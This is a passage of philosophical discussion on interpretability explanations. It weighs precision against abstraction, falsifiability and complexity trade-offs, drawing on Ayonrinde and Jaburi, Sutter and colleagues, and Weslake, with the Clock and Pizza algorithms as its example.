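Precision is the virtue most at odds with abstraction. We can predict every score exactly from the weights, while the algorithm only partly determines the scores and so applies to more networks. If a more abstract explanation applies wherever a less abstract one does, it is true of every network the less abstract one is true of. That makes it more likely to be true, but only because it rules out less, and the virtue of precision is meant to count against explanations that rule out less.

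Two items on the list bear on the problem of mappings. Ayonrinde and Jaburi require every valid explanation to be falsifiable. If any algorithm can match any network, passing the test is no evidence for a particular algorithm, and the claim that a network runs it is hardly falsifiable. Their measure of how hard an explanation is to vary subtracts the explanation's complexity from the logarithm of the probability it gives to the data. A mapping that needs a large network would be penalized heavily for complexity. Sutter and colleagues think we have no principled way to trade accuracy against complexity. This measure is at least a definite way to do it, although the result depends on how we measure complexity.

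The differences make sense because the two accounts have different purposes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want to choose between rival explanations, of which at most one may be true. The virtues they list could help decide whether the modular addition network runs the Clock or the Pizza algorithm. Weslake compares explanations that can all be true, such as one that cites the network's weights and one that cites the correct algorithm. Someone who used only Ayonrinde and Jaburi's list might still prefer the algorithmic explanation because it is shorter and helps predict what other networks will do, without considering how many possible systems it applies to.
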